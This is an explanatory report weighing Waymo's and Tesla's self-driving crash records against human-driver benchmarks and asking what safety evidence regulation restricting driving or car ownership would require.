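# Must self-driving cars be proven safer than human drivers before regulation can discourage private car ownership?

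## Driving, owning and using a car: what regulation can discourage

A self-driving car is a car whose automated driving system does all the driving under stated conditions, with no human supervising. The US market leader is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo runs its cars as robotaxis, a company-run fleet that customers hire by the trip. Its service had reached 14 cities by early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October Waymo opened it to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported in Hubbard (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

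Waymo's cars also seem to crash less often than human drivers, with a crash rate per mile 68% lower according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). If computers drive more safely than people, a government might take that as a reason to discourage people from driving, or even from owning a car. But whether it must first prove that computers are safer depends a good deal on what "must" means and on exactly what the government wants to discourage.

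Two members of Congress have cited safety as a reason to allow self-driving cars on the road. In February 2026 a House panel advanced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill on federal rules for such cars. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) quotes Representative Gus Bilirakis, a subcommittee chair, calling them "a tool to save lives by reducing human error". The bill's sponsor, Bob Latta, made a similar point in Transportation Today's *Legislation introduced to safeguard autonomous vehicles*. A proposal to take human-driven cars off the road would need a different argument.

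### Three things a rule can discourage

Governments can use a tax, a harder test, a cap or an outright ban to discourage driving, owning or using a car. A licence test restricts driving, meaning controlling the vehicle. Singapore's quota on the number of cars restricts owning, but anyone with a licence can still drive someone else's car. A charge for entering a city centre at busy hours restricts use, and the driver pays the same whether the car is their own or borrowed.

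Rules on driving, owning and using a car affect different people. An estimated 92% of American households had at least one vehicle in 2022, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), and private vehicles account for 87% of all trips. Yet the Pew Research Center found that 10% of adults seldom or never drive, including 6% who do not drive at all. Some of these non-drivers presumably live in a household with a car and ride in it every week. A ban on human driving, which some writers have proposed, would not restrict anything they do themselves, but it could leave them without a lift. A cap on ownership could take away the household's car while letting everyone keep their licence.

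Automation has made it less obvious who counts as the driver. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into numbered levels, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) describes the relevant ones. At Level 2, which includes systems sold by General Motors and Ford, the car steers and brakes, but a human must stay alert and ready to take over at any time. This is driver assistance, so the human is still driving. A Level 3 car can drive without constant supervision in certain conditions, but someone must sit in the driver's seat and respond when the system signals that it needs help. Very few Level 3 cars exist. Level 4 is the self-driving car as defined above, such as Waymo's robotaxis, which does all the driving itself within its conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere in any conditions, but nobody has built one.

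The "stated conditions", which engineers call the operational design domain, can include an area, a time of day and kinds of weather. They limit what any safety record can prove, because a fleet that has driven only in certain cities has a record only for those cities. A Level 4 record also doesn't carry over to driver assistance, which has different kinds of risks. IIHS points out that supervising a Level 2 system is monotonous enough to tire people's attention, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. The SELF DRIVE Act would count Levels 3, 4 and 5 together as automated driving systems, which would put a Level 3 car that still depends on a human in the driver's seat in the same legal category as a robotaxi.

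With the driver and the owner separated, there are four kinds of car:

| | A household keeps the car | A company runs it in a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| **A person drives** (with or without driver assistance) | The ordinary private car | Company-run taxis, rental cars |
| **A computer drives** (Level 4) | The personal self-driving car | The robotaxi |

Self-driving cars have a safety advantage if they crash less often per mile than human drivers do under comparable conditions. This is a comparison between the top row and the bottom row. Such an advantage can be a reason to want fewer people driving, but it is not by itself a reason to want fewer households to own cars, since a household owns one of the two cars in the bottom row.

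People conflate driving with owning a car because almost nobody owns a self-driving car at the moment. Truslow and Higgins, in a paper for the Eno Center for Transportation, a policy institute, describe personal self-driving cars as not commercially available, so anyone who wants a computer to do the driving has to hire a robotaxi. They expect robotaxis, human-driven taxis and ordinary private cars to share the roads for the foreseeable future. The ride-hailing company Lyft paid for the research, and a long future for mixed fleets would suit it, although the Eno Center kept editorial control. If personal self-driving cars do go on sale, a household could get the full safety benefit of computer driving and still own a car.

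One safety argument does bear on ownership. *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, notes that the average American vehicle is more than twelve years old, that a robotaxi fleet is likely to stay much newer and better maintained, and that newer cars protect people better. That seems right, but it is an argument for newer cars, and a government could act on it by paying households to scrap old vehicles without moving anyone into a fleet.

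### What a crash rate measures

A crash rate is the number of crashes, injuries or deaths divided by the miles driven. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes the official count of deaths on American roads. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the year's deaths at 36,640 over about 3.3 trillion miles. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the second-lowest rate on record. The count includes people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, whether or not they were in a vehicle.

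The newest figures, from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, show an estimated 16,750 deaths from January to June 2026, a rate of 1.02. The comparable 2025 figure is the 1.05 for the same months, not the full-year 1.10, because the second half of the year is usually deadlier. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, estimates a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. Because the two estimates differ by about 10%, a claimed safety advantage of only a few percent deserves caution.

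The number of crashes in a country is the crash rate per mile multiplied by the miles driven, and a government can try to lower either one. Replacing human drivers with computers that drive better lowers the rate. Limiting ownership or charging for road use mostly lowers the miles, which should reduce crashes even if each car stays just as dangerous. A government can therefore defend a limit on cars as a safety measure without mentioning self-driving cars.

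Robotaxis could also offset some of their safety benefit by adding miles. *Regulating Robotaxis* warns that they will compete with walking, cycling and public transport as well as with private cars, and that cheaper, easier travel may lead people to travel more. But if crashes are 68% rarer per mile, miles would have to roughly triple before total crashes returned to their original level. That much extra traffic seems unlikely, and the stronger objections to extra miles concern congestion and pollution.

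### What it takes to show that a car is safer

Crash rates for human drivers and self-driving cars are hard to compare fairly because people and companies do not report the same events. IIHS estimates that around half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, never reach the police. Self-driving companies had to log even trivial incidents until a federal rule changed in 2025, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Comparing the raw numbers would therefore make self-driving cars look far worse than they are. IIHS researchers instead read the reports one by one and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads, with the automation switched on, were serious enough for an ordinary person to have called the police. This was a sensible method, but it relied on judgement, and a stricter or looser reader would have got a somewhat different rate.

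Death rates also vary by place. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A fleet that matched the national average would compare well with human drivers in New Mexico and badly with those in Rhode Island. The human benchmark, the crash rate of human-driven cars used for comparison, therefore has to come from the same sort of roads that the fleet uses.

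The IIHS study covered about 50 million driverless miles, a distance over which human drivers would cause roughly 0.55 deaths at the national rate. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a 58% chance of covering that distance without a death, so a record of no deaths would be weak evidence that the fleet was safer. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of seeing no deaths over *m* miles is roughly e^(−*rm*). For that chance to fall below 5%, the usual standard in statistics, *m* has to be about 3/*r*. With the national rate as *r*, that is some 270 million miles without a death. This calculation treats each death as a separate event, and the national rate is a crude benchmark for city streets. Ordinary crashes are far more common than deaths, so researchers can show that a fleet crashes or injures people less often well before they can show that it kills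 people less often.

People outside the company also need to be able to check its safety record. Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but are not required to report their miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The crash rates of all other operators are therefore unknown. Even the institute's independent study relies on mileage figures supplied by Waymo. A new federal law might not help much. In testimony to a House committee in January 2026, Brooks (2026) objected that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require less crash reporting than NHTSA already collects, and would permit commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

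### Two thresholds, and three senses of "must"

"Safe enough" can mean safe enough to be allowed on the road, or so much safer than human driving that the government may restrict human driving. Arguments about self-driving cars often switch between these two meanings.

A law can allow self-driving cars on the road without requiring a comparison with human drivers. The SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The bill's list of required contents includes the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable performance, but no comparison with human crash rates.

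Restricting human driving on safety grounds requires comparing self-driving cars with more than the average human driver. That average includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so a fleet that beats it may still be less safe than a careful, sober driver. People also need an alternative that is available where they live at a price they can afford, and a service in 14 cities doesn't give most of the country one. Crash rates also leave out some harms, since a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may do serious damage without hitting anything. San Diego's city council called for more safeguards in September 2026 after robotaxis had got in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

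"Must" is also ambiguous. In the legal sense, proof is necessary only if a statute, constitution or court decision requires it, and the answer can differ between measures. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that federal and state authorities already require more incident reporting from developers of automated driving than from ordinary motorists, and that states such as California also set higher insurance minimums for them.

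The moral sense concerns what a government owes the people it restricts. Giving up driving is a loss, and a severe one for someone with no other way to get to work, so it seems fair to ask for good evidence before a government imposes it in the name of safety. But waiting also does harm, since about 100 people a day die on American roads. The evidence needed depends on the reason for the rule. A charge that makes drivers pay for the congestion they cause needs evidence about congestion, and how well a computer drives has no obvious bearing on that.

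Political necessity concerns what voters and councils will accept, and it can differ from the other two kinds. *Regulating Robotaxis* cites a federal advisory committee that in 2024 wanted to hold conventional driving to the same safety standards as automated driving, but acknowledged that this might not be politically viable. Nine in ten households own a vehicle, so the committee had reason to doubt it. Even with good safety numbers, robotaxis have faced opposition in some places. A bill to allow them in Washington, DC, stalled in November 2026 amid arguments over jobs and public safety, according to Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*. In Minneapolis, council members proposed that companies put a paid human monitor in each car, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*.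 MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026) gives their reasons as safety and the livelihoods of Uber and Lyft drivers, and a lower crash rate addresses only the first.

Governments have restricted cars and drivers for more than a century, mostly when there were no self-driving cars to compare them with. For each existing rule or new proposal, it helps to ask what it restricts (driving, owning or using a car), on what grounds, and whether anyone had to find an alternative safer before it could take effect.

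## Waymo's driverless cars compared with human drivers

Most of the evidence that computers now drive more safely than people comes from Waymo's fleet. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to Waymo's safety data page, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rate was 0.01 per million miles, 95% lower than the human rate of 0.21.

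Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 180. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that the company describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That is true of serious injuries, where the human rate is nearly 20 times Waymo's, but for all injury crashes it is between five and six times Waymo's.

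### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports that NHTSA has required self-driving companies to file since 2021. It counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car or the car was legally parked between trips. The police records used for the human figures don't count such vehicles either.

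The company then sorts crashes by outcome. An injury crash is one in which anybody involved, inside or outside the Waymo, reported any injury. This definition is broad, and Waymo broadened it further in October 2024, when its staff began reading the reports for injuries of unknown severity and counting those too, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). For serious injuries, Waymo asks for the police report and counts the crash if the police recorded anyone as incapacitated or killed. It also counts crashes in which an airbag went off, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of who was hurt.

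Waymo no longer compares its crashes that only damaged property with those of human drivers, because no set of human crash data follows the federal reporting rule that took effect in June 2025. Under that rule, a company must report damage above $1,000, as well as smaller damage if its car hit another vehicle or an object, or if no other vehicle was involved.

The human benchmark comes from state police records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly twice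 as bad as it is.

Waymo then adjusts the human figures in two ways, both of which can raise the benchmark. The first accounts for unreported injury crashes, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of the national total, so Waymo counts every 68 police-reported injury crashes as about 100. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from city to city. It doesn't correct the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks for under-reporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

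The second adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. For a robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown, the comparable human rate is 4.8. Waymo does this calculation with small map squares instead of two districts, weighting the human crash rate in each square by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

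Some differences remain between Waymo's driving and the human benchmark. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark to match the hours its cars drive. None of its main cities gets much snow. The files it released in September 2025 used a 2022 benchmark, and human driving has become less deadly since then, although by far less than 82%. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the benchmark because its cars have driven few freeway miles so far. The comparison therefore offers no evidence about freeways, which matters for national policy because a lot of ordinary driving happens on them.

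### Where the advantage is large and where it is small

The advantage varies a great deal by type of crash. These are the injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles, set against the number that human drivers would have had:

| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
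| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Secondary to another crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Almost half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided were at intersections, while almost half of those they still have are front-to-rear. The pattern looks stable, since an earlier release from Waymo showed 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 44% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers had. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2025), a paper by Waymo researchers covering the first 56.7 million miles, found no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse than people.

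The front-to-rear figure is weak because one bad driver is enough to cause such a crash, and that driver is usually behind the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the IIHS study, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that figure is based on 13 crashes, too few to rule out no difference.

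In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026), an independent researcher, found the same imbalance across all the companies that report to NHTSA. For every 100 fairly severe rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a self-driving car from behind, there were about 12 in which a self-driving car hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every rear-end crash between two of them has one driver who hits and one who is hit.

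Abrupt braking could also produce this pattern, since a car that stops needlessly is more likely to be hit from behind. Jang looked for signs of it and didn't find them. The self-driving cars in these rear-end crashes were stationary at impact 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This isn't conclusive, but if Waymo's cars braked badly, one would also expect them to be hit from behind more often than other cars, and they don't seem to be. If human drivers cause most of the remaining crashes, Waymo's crash rate would probably fall further on roads with fewer human drivers. Advocates of restricting human driving could fairly cite this.

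### Two outside checks

The IIHS study's 68% reduction covers 2021 to 2024. Like Waymo, the study used federal crash reports and police data, but most of its methods were different. Teoh and colleagues did not reweight by street or correct for crashes that people fail to report. Instead, they judged for themselves which self-driving crashes a person would have reported.

They seem to have judged well. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises Waymo's crash rate. And when Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the same kind of reports, it classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. If Waymo's crash count rose in that proportion, its advantage would shrink from 68% to about 61%.

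The sample is also large enough to support the overall result. Waymo had 64 crashes that met the test, and the 95% confidence interval is 60% to 75% fewer such crashes than human drivers. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%, even though the two research teams built their benchmarks differently.

Insurance claims offer a way to compare safety without involving the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. The human data covered more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Liability claims also come closer to measuring fault, because people generally claim against the side they blame.

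Jang (2026) notes in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* that those percentages are based on nine property claims and only two injury claims. If the true average for that distance were five or six injury claims, seeing only two would not be surprising, and the advantage would still be large, but nearer 80% than 92%.

Swiss Re also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, only slightly smaller advantages than against cars of all ages. These figures imply that drivers of newer cars had roughly 15 to 20% fewer claims than drivers overall. The age of the car therefore explains only a little of Waymo's advantage, and paying households to scrap old vehicles would prevent far fewer claims than matching Waymo's record would.

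### Why San Francisco looks so different

In San Francisco, the IIHS study found only 35% fewer crashes. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result in any of the three cities where it has driven most. The gap is alarming at first sight, because San Francisco is the hardest place on the list to drive and a sceptic might suspect that the cars struggle there. Breaking the figures down by severity makes it much less alarming. All of the rates below are per million miles, with Waymo's first:

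| | All police-reportable crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes (Teoh and colleagues) | Injury crashes (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 v 4.63 (−76%) | 0.25 v 1.33 (−81%) | 0.56 v 1.95 (−71%) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 v 2.40 (−35%) | 0.31 v 1.27 (−76%) | 0.67 v 6.71 (−90%) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 v 4.01 (−71%) | 0.39 v 1.73 (−77%) | 0.86 v 2.49 (−65%) |
| Austin | 3.60 v 3.48 (+3%) | 0 v 1.42 (−100%) | 0.52 v 3.25 (−84%) |

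In the institute's own data, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, a similar reduction to the one in Los Angeles. The human rate for all crashes in San Francisco, 2.40, is barely half the rate in Phoenix, probably because the police don't record many minor crashes there rather than because people drive twice as well. Injury crashes make up 53% of recorded human crashes in San Francisco but only 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if the San Francisco police recorded few crashes that only dented cars.

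Waymo has made the same complaint about California's police data and stopped displaying comparisons of police-reported crashes in June 2025 for that reason. It left the figures in its downloadable files, which makes it less likely that it was hiding an unflattering number. Streetsblog SF's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also raised inconsistent police reporting as a possible explanation for the 35%. The reporting threshold is also lower in Arizona ($300 of damage) than in California ($1,000), which adds minor human crashes to the Phoenix total.

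That explains only the low figure. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the institute's 1.27, though both are nominally for the same place. The 32% correction accounts for some of the gap, since Waymo's benchmark would be about 4.6 without it. Geography probably explains most of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars at the time operated roughly within San Francisco itself. Waymo also reweighted its benchmark toward the dense streets its cars use most.

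Waymo's choice seems better for judging how well its cars drive, because a taxi on a downtown street faces the risks of that street. But nobody outside the company has published an equally detailed benchmark, so the 90% figure deserves less confidence than the five-city average. Even in the comparison least favourable to Waymo, its cars' injury rate is 47% lower. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because it sets the company's own rate of 0.67, which includes trivial injuries, against the institute's human rate of 1.27, which leaves out injuries not reported to the police.

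The 3% increase in Austin, which the institute's press release gave as 4%, is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

### Objections to the numbers

In January 2026, six months before the IIHS study, Zipper's Bloomberg feature *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answered "We Don't Know". In July, Axios made the milder complaint that companies report their data so inconsistently that no common yardstick exists.

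One reason for doubt is that all of the mileage figures come from Waymo. But Waymo would have had to overstate its miles more than fivefold to hide an injury rate as bad as the human one, and it publishes them city by city, where an error that large would be hard to miss. Jang's study of crash types doesn't use mileage. It compares the share of crashes that fall into each type. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of self-driving cars' crashes than of human drivers'. Such a study can't show that self-driving cars crash less, but these two types are also the ones that fall furthest in Waymo's mileage-based figures, which would be an odd coincidence if the mileage were badly wrong.

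A better objection is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their crash sample were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes in which the Waymo car was occupied. Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries therefore comes from empty cars rather than from how the cars drive.

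Jang tried to measure how much empty cars contribute to the difference in crash severity. Among fairly severe crashes, 66% of those involving human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of those involving driverless cars and 44% of those involving driverless cars with a passenger on board. Empty cars thus account for about 42% of the gap. This only partly weakens the evidence for Waymo's safety, because it concerns how severe crashes are and not how often they happen. As a rough check, if every Waymo had carried a passenger and its injury rate had risen in the same proportion as from 28% to 44%, the rate would have gone from 0.67 to about 1.05. Waymo's advantage over human drivers would then be 72%, or about 59% without the 32% under-reporting correction.

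Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its cars had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag did so. That is a good answer, and airbag deployment is probably the best single measure for this purpose. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to injury may benefit the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit. But for a household deciding whether to give up its car, the relevant risk is the risk while riding, and 72% is a better guess at the reduction in that risk than 82%.

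Critics also object that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Including them seems right for deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because robotaxi trips replace an average mix of human trips. It doesn't seem right for deciding on a rule that would stop careful people from driving.

There is no good estimate of how often careful drivers crash. Calculating a rate requires both crashes and miles, and although the police record how many drivers in crashes were drunk, no one records how many miles people drive sober. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average, their rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 64% lower. To match Waymo, they would need less than a fifth as many as the average. Some very careful drivers may manage that on familiar roads, but it seems unlikely that most sober drivers do, especially as they can't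 stop other people from running into them and Waymo's figures include those crashes.

Waymo has also used simulation to compare its cars with a model of a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. In another study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they should count for less than the road record because Waymo built the simulation and ran the tests.

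### Failures that a crash rate misses

A car can drive dangerously without hitting anything. In 2026 federal regulators investigated Waymo after its robotaxis passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, according to Skeptic. Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The company issued a recall, which for a robotaxi fleet can be a software update. Austin officials reported more incidents after an earlier update that should have helped.

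None of this shows up in the injury rate unless a car hits a child. Skeptic's defence is that human drivers illegally pass school buses by the thousands. That is true, but human drivers also meet far more school buses, and without a count of how many each group meets, we can't tell which does worse.

The same goes for a recall of 3,871 Waymo cars in 2026, after some of them drove into freeway work zones that were closed to traffic. The reports described 13 incidents and no crashes. A car among road workers is a hazard, and these incidents happened on freeways, which Waymo's safety comparison leaves out.

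If one person misunderstands the law on school buses, the driver in the next car probably understands it, but every Waymo with the same software makes the same mistake. One good update can correct the whole fleet, which driver education can't do for human drivers. But a bad update could make thousands of cars less safe overnight, and nobody could foresee this from a safety record built up over several years. A government that had pushed most people to stop driving would depend much more heavily on getting those updates right.

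Some incidents do count in the crash rate but are weak evidence on their own. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who had run into the street from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the injuries were minor. ABC7 News' *Tesla, Waymo defend autonomous vehicle safety as Congress weighs federal standards* reports that Waymo's representative at a Senate hearing cited internal analysis that the system "would have reacted faster" than an attentive human driver. That may well be right, given how much the car slowed, but Waymo was analyzing its own crash. Both NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations.

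Waymo's safety record may not carry over fully to new places. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, but its comparison with human drivers covers five areas, three of which supply 89% of the miles. Insurers have to set a price before a fleet has any history in a city. In the insurance paper, Jang estimated how far an insurer should trust each city's own Waymo record, on a scale from 0 (ignore it and use the average of all cities) to 1 (rely on it entirely). The estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so even where Waymo has driven for years, the local record should carry less than half the weight. For a city with snow and no Waymo history, a prediction has to rely entirely on data from other cities. Waymo's record is also very weak evidence about the safety of other companies' cars. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, ended its driverless service in 2023 after one of its cars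 dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### What the record can say about deaths

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This is the 3/*r* rule from the previous section, with *r* set to the death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. No fleet had come close to driving that far by 2016.

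Waymo's total at the end of June 2026 was 271.3 million miles, and since its cars drive millions of miles a week, it must have passed RAND's figure soon afterwards. Passing that figure meets RAND's test only if there were no deaths. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for Waymo because it counts people killed, on all kinds of road, while a fleet's record counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as one death but two vehicles. The IIHS paper has a more suitable figure. In the cities it studied, excluding freeways, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate, so it halves the minimum distance without a fatal crash to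 about 136 million miles.

At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. It counts them in its "serious injury or worse" category, and its published rates imply that this category contains only three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. At most three of Waymo's crashes were therefore fatal, unless it is missing the police report for another severe crash. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024.

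What this proves depends on how many of the three were fatal:

| Fatal crashes in Waymo's record | Chance that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had that many or fewer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

If Waymo's cars have been involved in no deaths or one, the result would meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, and it would be reasonable to conclude that they are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers on these streets. Two deaths would narrowly miss the standard, and three would clearly miss it. The human rate is only approximate because it weights cities by how much people drive in them, not by how much Waymo does, so a more accurate rate could change the borderline results. Even so, Waymo's reason for not giving the number seems weak. A count between zero and three would be quite informative, and an outside researcher could compile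 it from the federal crash reports, which have a field for deaths.

Serious injuries are much easier to judge because they are roughly ten times as common. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet can show that it is safer by driving about 14 million miles without one. Waymo's cars drove more than that in Phoenix alone in 2024. Over the full 271.3 million miles, Waymo had three such crashes, while human drivers would have had 58. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, and even if Waymo has been fairly lucky, the true reduction is probably at least 85%.

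The low number of serious injuries in Waymo's crashes is good indirect evidence that its cars also kill fewer people than human drivers do, because the same factors, especially speed, cause both injuries and deaths. It isn't proof, because a system could handle ordinary hazards very well and still fail badly in some rare situation that kills people. Such failures might occur around school buses or in closed work zones.

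All of these calculations also treat 271.3 million miles as the record of a single driver, although Waymo has changed its software many times over those miles. Jang's insurance paper treats each release as a new risk, so Waymo's software in mid-2023 and mid-2024 would count as two different drivers. Waymo answers that researchers routinely pool different versions when they study safety technology such as automatic braking, and that most of its miles are recent. Roughly a third of them date from the first half of 2026. Pooling is hard to avoid in any case, because if each release's effect on deaths had to be proven from its own miles alone, Waymo would replace the software long before the proof was complete.

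Waiting for complete proof also does harm. Waymo cites another RAND study, which modelled putting self-driving cars on sale when they were only slightly safer than people, compared with waiting years for them to become much safer. Releasing them early prevented more harm. This is a strong argument for allowing the cars on the road before anyone can be certain about deaths, but a much weaker one for taking human drivers off the road at the same point. If the early evidence turns out to be wrong, people who have had to stop driving may lose a great deal, while those who can choose a robotaxi lose little.

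## Tesla and privately owned self-driving cars

Waymo owns, maintains and runs every car in its safety record. Whether that record applies to privately owned self-driving cars depends on what those cars would be like, and Tesla is the best-known candidate to make them. Tesla offers both a driver-assistance system for its customers' cars and a robotaxi service, which people often confuse because they use similar software.

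Tesla's system for customers is called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns using eight cameras, while a person watches the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European approval, classifies FSD as Level 2 driver assistance. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has promoted it as "safer mobility" for older people. But Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road. The people who would gain most from a self-driving car may be the least able to supervise FSD.

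Tesla's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody supervising from inside the car. The company began removing its safety monitors in January 2026, and on September 3 it put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), the robotaxi service covers six metropolitan areas, but most of the zones are small and the cars largely stay off highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a safety driver still sits in every car. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California the data the state requires for anything above Level 2.

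### What the robotaxi crashes show

Tesla's robotaxis had covered nearly 2 million driverless miles by the end of September 2026, less than 1% of Waymo's total. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in the reports to NHTSA and 19 more with a safety monitor on board. The 24 driverless crashes amount to about 12 per million miles.

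The newsletter's title overstates the evidence, because these numbers include minor bumps that a human driver would never report. If the 22% share of police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study applied here, Tesla would have had about five such crashes, or 2.6 per million miles. That is twice Waymo's rate in the IIHS study but within the range for human drivers in the cities the study covered. Tesla's true share is probably higher, because the 2025 rule change removed some trivial incidents from the reports. There are too few crashes to tell whether Tesla's robotaxis are somewhat better or somewhat worse than human drivers.

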